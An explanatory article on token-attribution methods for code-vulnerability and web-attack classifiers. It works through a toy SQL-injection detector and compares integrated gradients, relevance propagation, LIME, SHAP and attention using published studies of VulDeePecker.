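# Explaining classifiers of code and network traffic by token attribution

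## How a label is traced back to tokens

Token attribution is a way of explaining how a text classifier labeled a particular input. It gives each token, or piece of the text, a number for how much it contributed to the label. Researchers first developed the methods on photographs and ordinary prose, and later applied them to security detectors, which are classifiers that label source code as vulnerable or network traffic as an attack.

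A label alone does not show an analyst where in the input the problem lies. Pintore, Piras and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) that vulnerability detectors flag a whole function at once. A programmer who wants to repair the fault still has to find the line. Similarly, an HTTP request, the message that a browser sends to a server, may carry dozens of parameters and headers, and the label "attack" does not show which of them are malicious.

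The analyst also has to decide whether to believe the label. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out posts right. An explanation of one prediction attributed it mainly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the dataset without causing it, is called a shortcut. The accuracy figure could not reveal the shortcut because the held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

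### From text to a score

A neural network computes with numbers, so software must first convert the text into them. It normalises the text, splits it into units called tokens, looks up each token's integer in a fixed vocabulary, and pads or cuts the sequence to a standard length. Most transformer-based detectors, according to Pintore and colleagues, split the text by byte pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs, so common words become single tokens. It splits a word that isn't in the vocabulary into the largest fragments that are. The C function name `strcpy` might remain one token, while a programmer's own `parse_hdr_len` becomes four or five. Code beyond the length limit never reaches the network, so no attribution method can give it a score.

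Some detectors change the text before they split it into tokens. VulDeePecker, a vulnerability detector from 2018, replaces the programmer's own names with placeholders such as VAR0 and FUN0. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) includes samples of the resulting code. An explanation of VulDeePecker's output can point to VAR0, but not to the name it replaced.

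Each integer then selects a vector of several hundred numbers, the token's embedding, and the network transforms these vectors layer by layer. In a transformer, every layer mixes the tokens' vectors by attention. The layer multiplies its input by three trained matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

where d is the length of a key vector and softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight with which the value of token j enters the new vector of token i. The language model BERT has 12 layers with 12 of these attention "heads" in each, and CodeBERT is its counterpart for code. At the end, a small classification layer turns the vector of a special token at the front of the text into a score. The label is the score compared with a threshold. Attribution methods explain the score.

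A toy detector makes the methods easy to compare. Take the parameter `id=7' OR 1=1`, a textbook SQL injection: the quote character closes a string in the database query behind the web page, and OR adds a condition that is always true. Let q be 1 if the request contains a quote and 0 if it does not, and let o record the word OR in the same way. The score is

F(q, o) = min(1, q + o)

Both tokens are present, so the score is 1, and either alone would have been enough. The whole detector fits on one line, so we can see that it relies equally on the quote and OR, and on nothing else in the request.

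### Removing a token, taking a gradient

The obvious experiment is to take out one token and see how far the score falls. For token i the attribution is

rᵢ = F(x) − F(x without token i)

and a text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model. On the toy detector the experiment fails. Without the quote, q + o is 1 and the score is still 1. The same happens without OR. Each token gets 0, as if neither mattered.

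A quicker version uses the gradient rᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the score changes when the input xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for all tokens. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value. The result here is also 0 for both tokens, because at q = o = 1 the sum is 2, well past the point where the minimum cuts it off, so a small change in either input leaves the score unchanged.

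This failure is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a network of the same shape as the toy detector. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes that every attribution method should satisfy an axiom called sensitivity. If an input differs from a neutral comparison input in only one feature, and the two get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom because of saturation. Detectors seem likely to saturate often, since a real attack string tends to contain several telltale tokens.

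### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy is to collect gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there" and runs in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the toy detector, the baseline is q = o = 0. At the point α on the path, both tokens have strength α, so their sum is 2α. The score rises until α = 0.5, with both gradients equal to 1, and is flat after that, with both gradients equal to 0. The integral for each token is therefore 0.5, so each token gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which equals F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness and holds for integrated gradients in general. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path, so users can check the approximation by comparing the total attribution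 with the difference in score. If the two do not match closely, more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%.

The method's weakness is its dependence on a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for every token. They concede that this is not a valid input but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Pintore and colleagues give a sequence of padding tokens as an example of a baseline. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, object that different baselines can yield different attributions for the same input, and this happens with the toy detector. Suppose the baseline already contains a quote, as some harmless requests do. The baseline then scores 1, only OR changes along the path, the gradient is 0 throughout, and both tokens get 0. The arithmetic is correct,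 but the method explains only the difference in score between the input and the baseline, and here both score 1.

Several uniqueness proofs support the integrated gradients formula. One shows that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight line always treats symmetrical inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, says these results strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs don't settle whether the intermediate points on the path, such as half a quote character, mean anything.

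### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another family of methods starts from the score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it arrives at the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for images, and *What is relevant in a text document?* carries it over to words. Its central requirement is a conservation rule. If Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i, then the sum over each layer must be the same, and equal to the score:

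Σ Rᵢ (layer 1) = Σ Rᵢ (layer 2) = … = F(x)

How a unit divides its relevance among the units below it is a matter of choice. A common recipe, the ε-rule, appears in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, and ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution.

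The relevance each token receives in the toy detector depends on how an engineer builds the network. If a single unit adds q and o and clips the sum at 1, that unit holds relevance 1. Each token supplied half of the unit's input, so each receives 0.5 when ε is tiny. The engineer could instead build the network as 1 − ReLU(1 − q − o), which gives the same score on every request. ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Here it receives −1 and outputs 0, so the whole score comes from the constant 1, which keeps all the relevance, and each token receives 0.

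Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They require implementation invariance, which means that networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists Shapley-based attribution as meeting this requirement and layer-wise relevance propagation as failing it.

Papers disagree on whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) escapes saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues say it does, because it uses large steps instead of infinitesimal ones. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear, so it would give zero wherever the gradient is zero. In the toy case, the ReLU version behaves as that paper predicts, but the clipped version does not, because its activation flattens at 1 rather than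 0. DeepLIFT, an alternative from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input. With an empty request as the reference, it gives 0.5 to each token in both versions, though it still fails implementation invariance on other examples. For transformers, Pintore and colleagues use AttnLRP, a descendant of LRP.

### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, needs no view of the network at all. It makes many copies of the input with random words missing, records the detector's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is a surrogate model, a stand-in simple enough for a person to read. LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

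Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the copies, Ω penalises complicated surrogates (for text it caps the number of words) and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

The toy request has four possible versions, with both tokens, only q, only o, or neither. Their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5q + 0.5o, which gives each token 0.5 and is off by 0.25 on every version. Without the constant term, each coefficient is 2/3. The weights have a larger effect. If the full request has weight 1, each version with one token missing has 0.5, and the empty version has 0.1, each coefficient drops to 0.2. The coefficients approach zero as the weight of the empty version does, because the other three versions all score 1. With a narrow kernel, LIME therefore gives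 nearly the same result as removing one token at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues note that, in general, the sampled neighbourhood is not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat region. LEMNA, a relative of LIME for security systems, fits a mixture of linear formulas instead of one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. The players here are tokens. Start from an empty input, add the tokens one by one in some order, and credit each token with the change in score at the moment it enters. Then average over all orders:

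φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [F(tokens before i, and i) − F(tokens before i)]

In the toy case, the quote and OR can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this averaging under the name SHAP and proved that only one additive attribution method has a set of desirable properties.

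Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for a function of 300 tokens, because the number of possible orders of n tokens grows as n!. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys approximations, including sampling and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with weights chosen so that its coefficients are Shapley values. Shapley values also require a definition of an "absent" token. Lundberg and Lee's original definition averages the model's output over possible values of the missing features, while many implementations substitute a fixed baseline.

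Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions on the toy detector, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assign the whole score to x₁, because the smaller input alone determines the minimum along the path, while Shapley values assign half to each input. The paper calls the preference for one or the other "somewhat subjective". Two sound methods can therefore give different attributions for the same detector without either being wrong.

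### Attention weights

A transformer already contains attention weights, which look like an explanation. To score each token, Pintore and colleagues add up the attention it receives from the others over all the heads of one layer. The attention a token gives out could not be used to rank tokens, because those weights sum to 1 for every token by construction.

The toy detector has no attention layer, but we can add one without changing the function it computes. The quote and OR each have the value 1, and every other token has the value 0. The score is the weighted average of these values, with nearly all the weight on suspicious tokens whenever any are present. When both tokens are present, the score is 1 whether the weights are 0.9 on the quote and 0.1 on OR, the reverse, or equal. An analyst who sees 0.9 on the quote would conclude that the quote caused the label.

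| Method | What it needs | Quote | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | Scores only | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | Model internals | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients (empty baseline) | Model internals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Model internals | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| LIME (equal weights) | Scores only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Scores only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weights | Model internals | any share | the rest |

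White-box methods need access to a classifier's internals, while black-box methods need only its scores. Warnecke and colleagues observe that people who run a detector usually have access to its neural network, so they can use white-box methods. Black-box methods are most useful when an auditor can only query a remote service.

### From tokens to lines and fields

Nobody fixes a token. Programmers work on lines, and analysts of web traffic on fields such as a parameter or a header, so the token scores have to go together into larger units. The usual way is to add them. Pintore and colleagues compute the relevance of line l as

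r_l = Σᵢ r_(l,i)

over its tokens i, and then rescale the lines to run from 0 to 1 so that different methods become comparable. (With integrated gradients there is an earlier sum as well, because a token's embedding has hundreds of dimensions and each gets its own attribution.)

Adding token scores works for the toy request, where the Shapley values for the `id` field sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the full score. In other cases, the sum can mislead. A long line with twenty tokens at 0.02 each totals 0.4 and ranks above a short line whose single decisive token has 0.3. A line with one token at +0.4 and another at −0.4 totals 0 and appears irrelevant. Scores from one-at-a-time removal add up to 0 for the `id` field, although deleting the whole field would take the score from 1 to 0.

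### The deletion test

There are many attribution methods and little agreement between them, so researchers wanted a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. The most common test is the deletion test, which removes the tokens that the attribution ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. A large fall counts in favour of the method.

Suppose the toy request has ten tokens. Integrated gradients give 0.5 to the quote and to OR, and 0 to the other eight. Removing one of these two tokens leaves the score at 1, so a tester who stops there will wrongly judge the attribution worthless. Removing both drops the score to 0. Plain gradients give all ten tokens 0, so the order of removal is arbitrary, and a random pair is the right one only one time in 45. The test therefore needs two removals to distinguish the methods. But the test measures only the ranking, so attention weights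 of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two tokens pass just as well, even though the split between them is meaningless.

A deeper problem with deleting tokens is that the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like the altered input in training. Sundararajan and colleagues noted this for images. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) raises the same problem for text and adds that redundancy keeps the score up after an important token is deleted. The toy detector is a pure case of this redundancy. In source code, a deletion can also leave something that no longer compiles.

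### Faithfulness and plausibility

The deletion test is meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert regards as the reason. An explanation can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose every attack in a training set came from the same testing tool, which wrote its name into the request's User-Agent header. A detector trained on this data may rely on the name alone. If it does, an attribution that highlights the header is faithful but will look absurd to an analyst, who would expect the quote and OR to be highlighted even though the model didn't use them.

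Comparing an attribution with human markings measures only its plausibility, unless we already know that the model reasons as people do. Sundararajan and colleagues mention such a test for images, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, part of the attribution lies on the leaf beneath the butterfly, and the network may well have used the leaf.

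Mihaila disagrees and considers agreement with human rationales the more principled measure where people must understand the output. His ExpNet is a small network that turns BERT's attention weights into token scores. He trained it on words that annotators (for two of the three datasets, a language model) had marked as justifying the label. On tasks absent from its training, it matched human markings better than thirteen other methods. On hate speech, for instance, its F1 score was 0.473, against 0.396 for the best of the other methods. Unexpected highlights are often the valuable ones in security, so this training is worrying for a detector that relies on a shortcut. It rewards highlights that look right to a person, whatever the classifier used, and includes only examples that the classifier got right.

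### The dispute over attention

Attention weights were for some years the most popular explanation, since they required no extra computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on eight classification datasets and two for question answering. Their main models were recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

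Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they have no relation. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on dataset and class, and the average between attention and one-at-a-time removal ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and removal mostly agreed better with each other than with attention. With a much simpler encoder that does not mix neighbouring words, τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing reduces agreement because, by the time attention is applied, the vector at one position already holds information from the rest of the text, so the weight on that position does not apply only to the word there.

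For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found sets that differed almost as much as is mathematically possible. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but an alternative set of weights that put it on "was" gave the same output. There were exceptions, such as recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicated the positive class and changing the weights did change the prediction.

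Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the figures on agreement but objected to the altered attention weights. They argued that a model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, and no one has shown that any model would produce the weights inserted by hand for each text. They also argued that the model reduces a film review of 179 words to a single number, so many sets of weights will naturally produce the same number. They concluded that attention offers an explanation, "not the explanation".

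They also ran their own tests, the simplest of which fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets F1 hardly changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's output, because the model doesn't need attention there. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they trained a network that sees each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with weights from the recurrent model and 0.863 with equal weights. Finally they trained whole models to behave like the original but with different attention weights. This was possible, though the weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had. When the isolated-word network used these new weights, it did badly on three of four datasets (0.700 on film reviews). On the fourth, anaemia, it did as well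 as with the original weights.

Neither side settled whether attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of removing one token at a time, and they say themselves that these measures are not ground truth. On the toy detector, these two methods agree perfectly and are both wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter's isolated-word test shows that attention picks out words useful for the task, but the original model could still have used other words or other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also act through routes such as the memory cell and the recurrent state.

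*Order in the Court* (2021) lists repairs to the attention mechanism, such as making the weights sparser or accounting for the size of the vectors they multiply. It also notes the question of why anyone should use attention as an explanation when dedicated attribution methods exist. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments that tested whether attention helps people understand a model, not whether it is faithful to the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the positions on whether attention is an explanation, including the view that the answer depends heavily on the task.

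Recent papers treat raw attention weights with more caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to produce a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received a 0.011 share of attention when the model produced it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The paper describes attention as a routing signal rather than a direct measure of what information the model uses. For vulnerability detection, Pintore and colleagues warn that code syntax and token position can bias raw attention, but they still compute it alongside AttnLRP and integrated gradients.

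## Six explanations of one vulnerability detector

Unlike the toy detector, a trained network doesn't let an analyst check an attribution against a formula, and two methods may give different answers. In a study first posted in 2019, Warnecke and colleagues examined how much the answers differ and which to prefer. They applied six methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) to four security systems from the literature. Three detect malware, and the fourth, VulDeePecker, looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

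### What VulDeePecker reads

In *VulDeePecker*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) described what they believed to be the first use of deep learning to find software vulnerabilities. The network takes in groups of related lines, which they call code gadgets, rather than whole functions. To build a code gadget, preprocessing software searches a program for a call to a library function such as `strcpy`, which copies a string, and collects the lines connected to the call's arguments, including lines in other functions. In their example, a `strcpy` call with two arguments yields eight lines, four from the function that contains the call and four from the main program.

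After replacing the programmer's names with placeholders, the software makes every gadget 50 tokens long. If a gadget is too long, it usually cuts tokens from the beginning to keep the library call at the end. A recurrent network then processes the tokens in both directions and outputs a score for "vulnerable".

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt this network and trained it on the gadgets for buffer errors, which are reads or writes outside the memory reserved for some data. Of these 39,757 gadgets, 10,444 are vulnerable. Most of the programs they come from are in SARD, a collection of test programs, some of them synthetic, that the US standards institute NIST maintains. The rebuilt network reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.819, below the 0.866 that Li and colleagues reported.

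### LEMNA, a method built for security

Five of the six methods came from general machine learning. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built the sixth, LEMNA, specifically for security systems. They criticized LIME for fitting a single linear formula around the input, where a deep network's score can bend sharply. They also objected that LIME treats tokens as independent, although a recurrent network responds to tokens in combination.

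LEMNA scores altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but fits a mixture of K linear formulas to the results:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

Here x records which tokens are present, βₖ holds the coefficients of formula k, πₖ is that formula's weight in the mixture and εₖ is random noise. LEMNA fits the mixture by alternating between assigning the copies to formulas and refitting each formula to its copies. It then takes the formula that best approximates the classifier near the input and ranks the tokens by that formula's coefficients.

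A constraint with the name "fused lasso" deals with the dependence between tokens. For every formula k it requires

Σⱼ |βₖ,ⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

so that neighbouring tokens get similar coefficients. Guo and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a product review. The explanation should be the whole phrase "not worth the price", where a method that treats words separately might return only "not".

LEMNA's developers tested it on networks that find where functions begin in compiled programs, and on a detector of malicious PDF files. On the compiled programs, its formulas approximated the network's score with a root mean square error of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME. When they blanked the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest out of 200, the network's answer stayed the same in at most a quarter of cases. They did not test LEMNA on source code, though they named detecting vulnerable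 code as a possible use.

### Different methods, different tokens

Warnecke and colleagues checked whether the choice of method matters before comparing the methods' quality. For each pair of methods, they computed the share of the ten highest-ranked tokens that the two had in common. Two random selections of ten from 50 tokens would share two on average, an overlap of 0.2. Some methods largely agreed on two of the malware detectors, but on VulDeePecker every method produced a different top ten.

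The explanations also differ in the sign of the attribution. In one gadget with a `strcpy` call, relevance propagation gave two variables positive scores, which count towards the label "vulnerable", while LIME gave them negative scores. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, also found opposite signs when they compared gradients, integrated gradients and LIME on a detector they had trained on VulDeePecker's dataset. Their snippet contained `wcscpy`, a function that copies wide-character strings. One method gave the function name a positive score, another gave it a negative score, and the third gave it a score near zero.

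### Six criteria

Since the methods are not interchangeable, Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for choosing among them. The first, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test. It records the score that remains after the k highest-ranked tokens are gone:

DAₖ(x) = F(x with its k highest-ranked tokens set to zero)

For VulDeePecker, they replaced each removed token with a vector of zeros. They plotted the remaining score against k and measured the area under the curve. A small area means the score fell early.

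Descriptive sparsity measures how few tokens an explanation highlights. An analyst can't study forty tokens at once, so a method that marks nearly every token is of little use even if it ranks them well. The calculation scales the attributions to run from −1 to 1 and finds the share that lies within a distance r of zero. Plotting this share as r grows from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the area under it is close to 1 when almost all tokens score about zero.

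The other criteria concern everyday use in a security team. A method is complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input, which is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. It is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same top tokens, and efficient if it doesn't delay the analyst's work. It is robust if an attacker can't separate the explanation from the prediction.

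These are the measurements for VulDeePecker, in order of deletion area:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity area (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
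| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1 | 0.00076 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |

Integrated gradients do far better on the deletion test than plain gradients, as expected if the detector's scores saturate. SHAP does worst, which is surprising given its strong theoretical basis. This may be partly because the software only estimates the Shapley values, and more than half of SHAP's top ten tokens changed between runs.

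LIME has the same instability and still has the smallest deletion area. The averages are consistent with two explanations. Deleting the four or five tokens that recur in its lists may cause most of the drop in the score, or deleting quite different sets of ten tokens may lower the score about equally well. In the second case, a good result on the deletion test doesn't show that a method has found the one set of tokens behind the label.

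LEMNA does badly on sparsity, and Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to the fused lasso. They set its bound, S, to 0.001 for VulDeePecker. Taken literally, this constraint keeps the largest and smallest coefficients in a formula within 0.001 of each other. After scaling, all the coefficients can end up close to 1, so the explanation highlights the whole snippet.

LEMNA also did worse than LIME on PDF malware, with a deletion area of 0.405 against 0.257, although Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better there than picking features at random. Both teams used the same 135 features. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear formulas instead of six, so the settings may explain the result. But Guo and colleagues had varied the number of formulas between four and six on compiled programs and seen almost no change.

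Incomplete explanations were a smaller problem for VulDeePecker than for the malware detectors. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA compare altered copies of an input that keep its label with copies that lose it, and Warnecke and colleagues found that about 5% of the copies should have the opposite label. Too few copies changed label for 7.1% of the VulDeePecker snippets, compared with 66.3% of the inputs to one of the two Android malware detectors. Nearly all of the affected VulDeePecker snippets were harmless, since blanking tokens rarely makes harmless code look vulnerable.

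Run-time matters most when explaining a whole dataset. At the speeds in the table, relevance propagation would need about 19 minutes for all 39,757 snippets, and LEMNA would need about 67 hours. The times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA exclude the time needed to create and classify the altered copies.

Based on all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and relevance propagation, or LIME for auditors who have no access to the network's internals. To get around that restriction, they also trained a copy of a malware detector on the original's outputs and applied relevance propagation to the copy. The copy's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 for Android apps and 0.55 for PDF files. They did not try this with VulDeePecker.

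### One buffer overflow, two explanations

One snippet from the VulDeePecker data shows how the disagreement affects an analyst. The program reserves a buffer, `data`, for 50 wide characters. It creates a second array, `source`, with room for 100, and fills it with the letter C using `wmemset`. It then copies 100 characters from `source` into `data` with `memmove`, which overflows `data`.

Integrated gradients highlight the call to `wmemset`. LIME highlights the call to `memmove` and marks `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would find LIME's explanation much more plausible, because the overflow happens in `memmove`, while `wmemset` only fills an array that is large enough.

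Whether LIME is also more faithful depends on what the network had to work with. These are three of the program's lines, with what remained of each after preprocessing:

| In the program | In the network's input |
|---|---|
| `data = new wchar_t[50];` | `INT0 ] ;` |
| `wchar_t source[100];` | `wchar_t VAR0 [ INT0 ] ;` |
| `memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));` | `memmove ( VAR0 , VAR1 , INT0 * sizeof ( wchar_t ) ) ;` |

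The 50-token limit cuts off the start of the snippet, including the part of the first line that shows what the program is reserving. The preprocessing also replaced the numbers with placeholders, and in the snippet as Warnecke and colleagues print it, 50 and 100 both became INT0. If a programmer fixed the overflow by changing the 50 to 100, the network's 50 input tokens would stay the same. The network would have to give both versions the same score, so the overflow itself can't be what led to the label.

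An expert would explain this snippet by comparing two sizes, but the network's input didn't include them. The network must have used something else that correlates with vulnerable code in the training data. That could be the presence of `wmemset`, if test programs with this flaw tend to fill their arrays that way. It could equally be the presence of `memmove`, in which case LIME would have highlighted the token the network used, though the prediction still wouldn't be based on the overflow itself.

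The deletion areas, 0.571 for LIME and 0.574 for integrated gradients, don't show which method explains this snippet better. They are averages over many snippets, and would be about the same if each method were much better than the other on half of them. Warnecke and colleagues suggest measuring descriptive accuracy on the snippet itself, but they don't report the result. An analyst would also want to run LIME several times first, because another run might highlight different tokens.

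Even a deletion test on the single snippet might not settle the matter. He and colleagues ran one on a different snippet from the same dataset, which their detector scored as 100% vulnerable. Deleting the fifth of the words that gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72.33%. Integrated gradients picked very different words, but deleting those lowered it by almost the same amount, 72.39%. Deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88.13%. He and colleagues call this problem "random dominance". If random deletion lowers the score more than deleting the words either method picked, a large fall is weak evidence that the deleted words were the reason for the label. Warnecke and colleagues give no deletion area for random removal, so it is hard to judge how good 0.571 is.

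### Brackets, semicolons and placeholder numbers

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as a security analyst would. For VulDeePecker, the highlighted tokens included many semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which occur in all C code, safe or not. The researchers took this as a sign that the network overfits, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of its training data instead of the task. All four systems relied partly on such peculiarities. The PDF detector, for example, gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document.

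The same attribution methods produced sensible results elsewhere, which suggests that the problem lies in the detectors rather than the methods. In an Android malware detector that works on raw bytecode, integrated gradients and relevance propagation highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every member of the GoldDream family. The sequence belongs to a routine that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

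*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) follows up on the suspicion about VulDeePecker by applying relevance propagation to the entire training set and counting how often each token is among the ten most relevant. The placeholder INT1 is the most frequent at 70.8%, followed by the opening bracket at 61.1% and the asterisk at 47.2%. The paper concludes that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts in the dataset.

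The counts alone are weaker evidence than they look, because a token that occurs four times in a 50-token snippet would land in a random selection of ten about 60% of the time, and opening brackets are common in C. The paper also finds that some buffer sizes occur almost only in harmless code. Of 116 buffers with 32 characters, 115 are in harmless snippets, while 74% of all snippets are harmless. A network could use such sizes as a shortcut, but the preprocessing replaces them with placeholders, so this network can't have learned the shortcut in that form.

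A second, more convincing experiment in the paper trains a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, on counts of short token sequences. The version with sequences of three tokens has no information about how the parts of a snippet fit together. At the same rate of false alarms (2.9%), it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, which has 18 times as many parameters, found 81.8%. This shows that a classifier can do very well on this dataset without following the flow of data from one line to another, which code gadgets were meant to capture, but it doesn't prove that VulDeePecker works in the same way.

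The problem persisted after VulDeePecker. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) argues that one often cannot tell whether a function is vulnerable without seeing code outside it, and asks how detectors still score so well. A simple classifier given only word counts also scored highly.

### Manipulated explanations

Warnecke and colleagues gave all six methods the lowest rating for robustness, based on published attacks rather than their own experiments. Some attacks change an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it but the explanation barely changes, which hides the attack from anyone who relies on the explanation to spot problems. Others leave the label unchanged and make the explanation show whatever the attacker wants.

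LIME and SHAP make copies of an input with random parts missing, and these copies don't look like real data. A dishonest model owner can therefore build a system that recognises the copies and answers them with a second, harmless-looking model. An auditor would get an explanation of that second model, while the real one handles real inputs. LEMNA depends on the same kind of copies, so Warnecke and colleagues expect it to be vulnerable too.

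These attacks came from fields such as image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount. Source code has no equivalent, since changing a token may stop the program from compiling. Warnecke and colleagues think attackers could adapt the methods to code, but this would take further research. Many of the attacks also require access to the model's parameters or control over how it answers queries.

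### Later comparisons

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images. They found the same general pattern, though they did not test source code. The methods differed widely in which features they marked as important, and those that work backwards through the network, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. But this ranking did not hold for every purpose. Plain gradients showed a difference between normal and manipulated samples that integrated gradients did not.

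He and colleagues tried to replace the deletion test with one less vulnerable to random dominance. In one of their tests, they gradually train a network to give a certain label whenever the input contains a trigger pattern, and save the network at several stages. As the trigger's effect grows, a faithful method should place more of its highest-ranked features on the pattern. In an example with images, the correlation between the strength of the trigger's effect and the number of top-ranked features on the pattern was 0.979 for gradients and 0.607 for LIME. Because the network trains on the altered inputs, they are not out-of-distribution in the way that code with parts deleted is.

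Every method seemed to fail on complex data under the traditional tests, but integrated gradients and a smoothed variant worked well under the new ones. This result is better evidence for half of Warnecke and colleagues' recommendation than the deletion areas were. It also fits Pintore and colleagues' choice of integrated gradients and AttnLRP in 2025.

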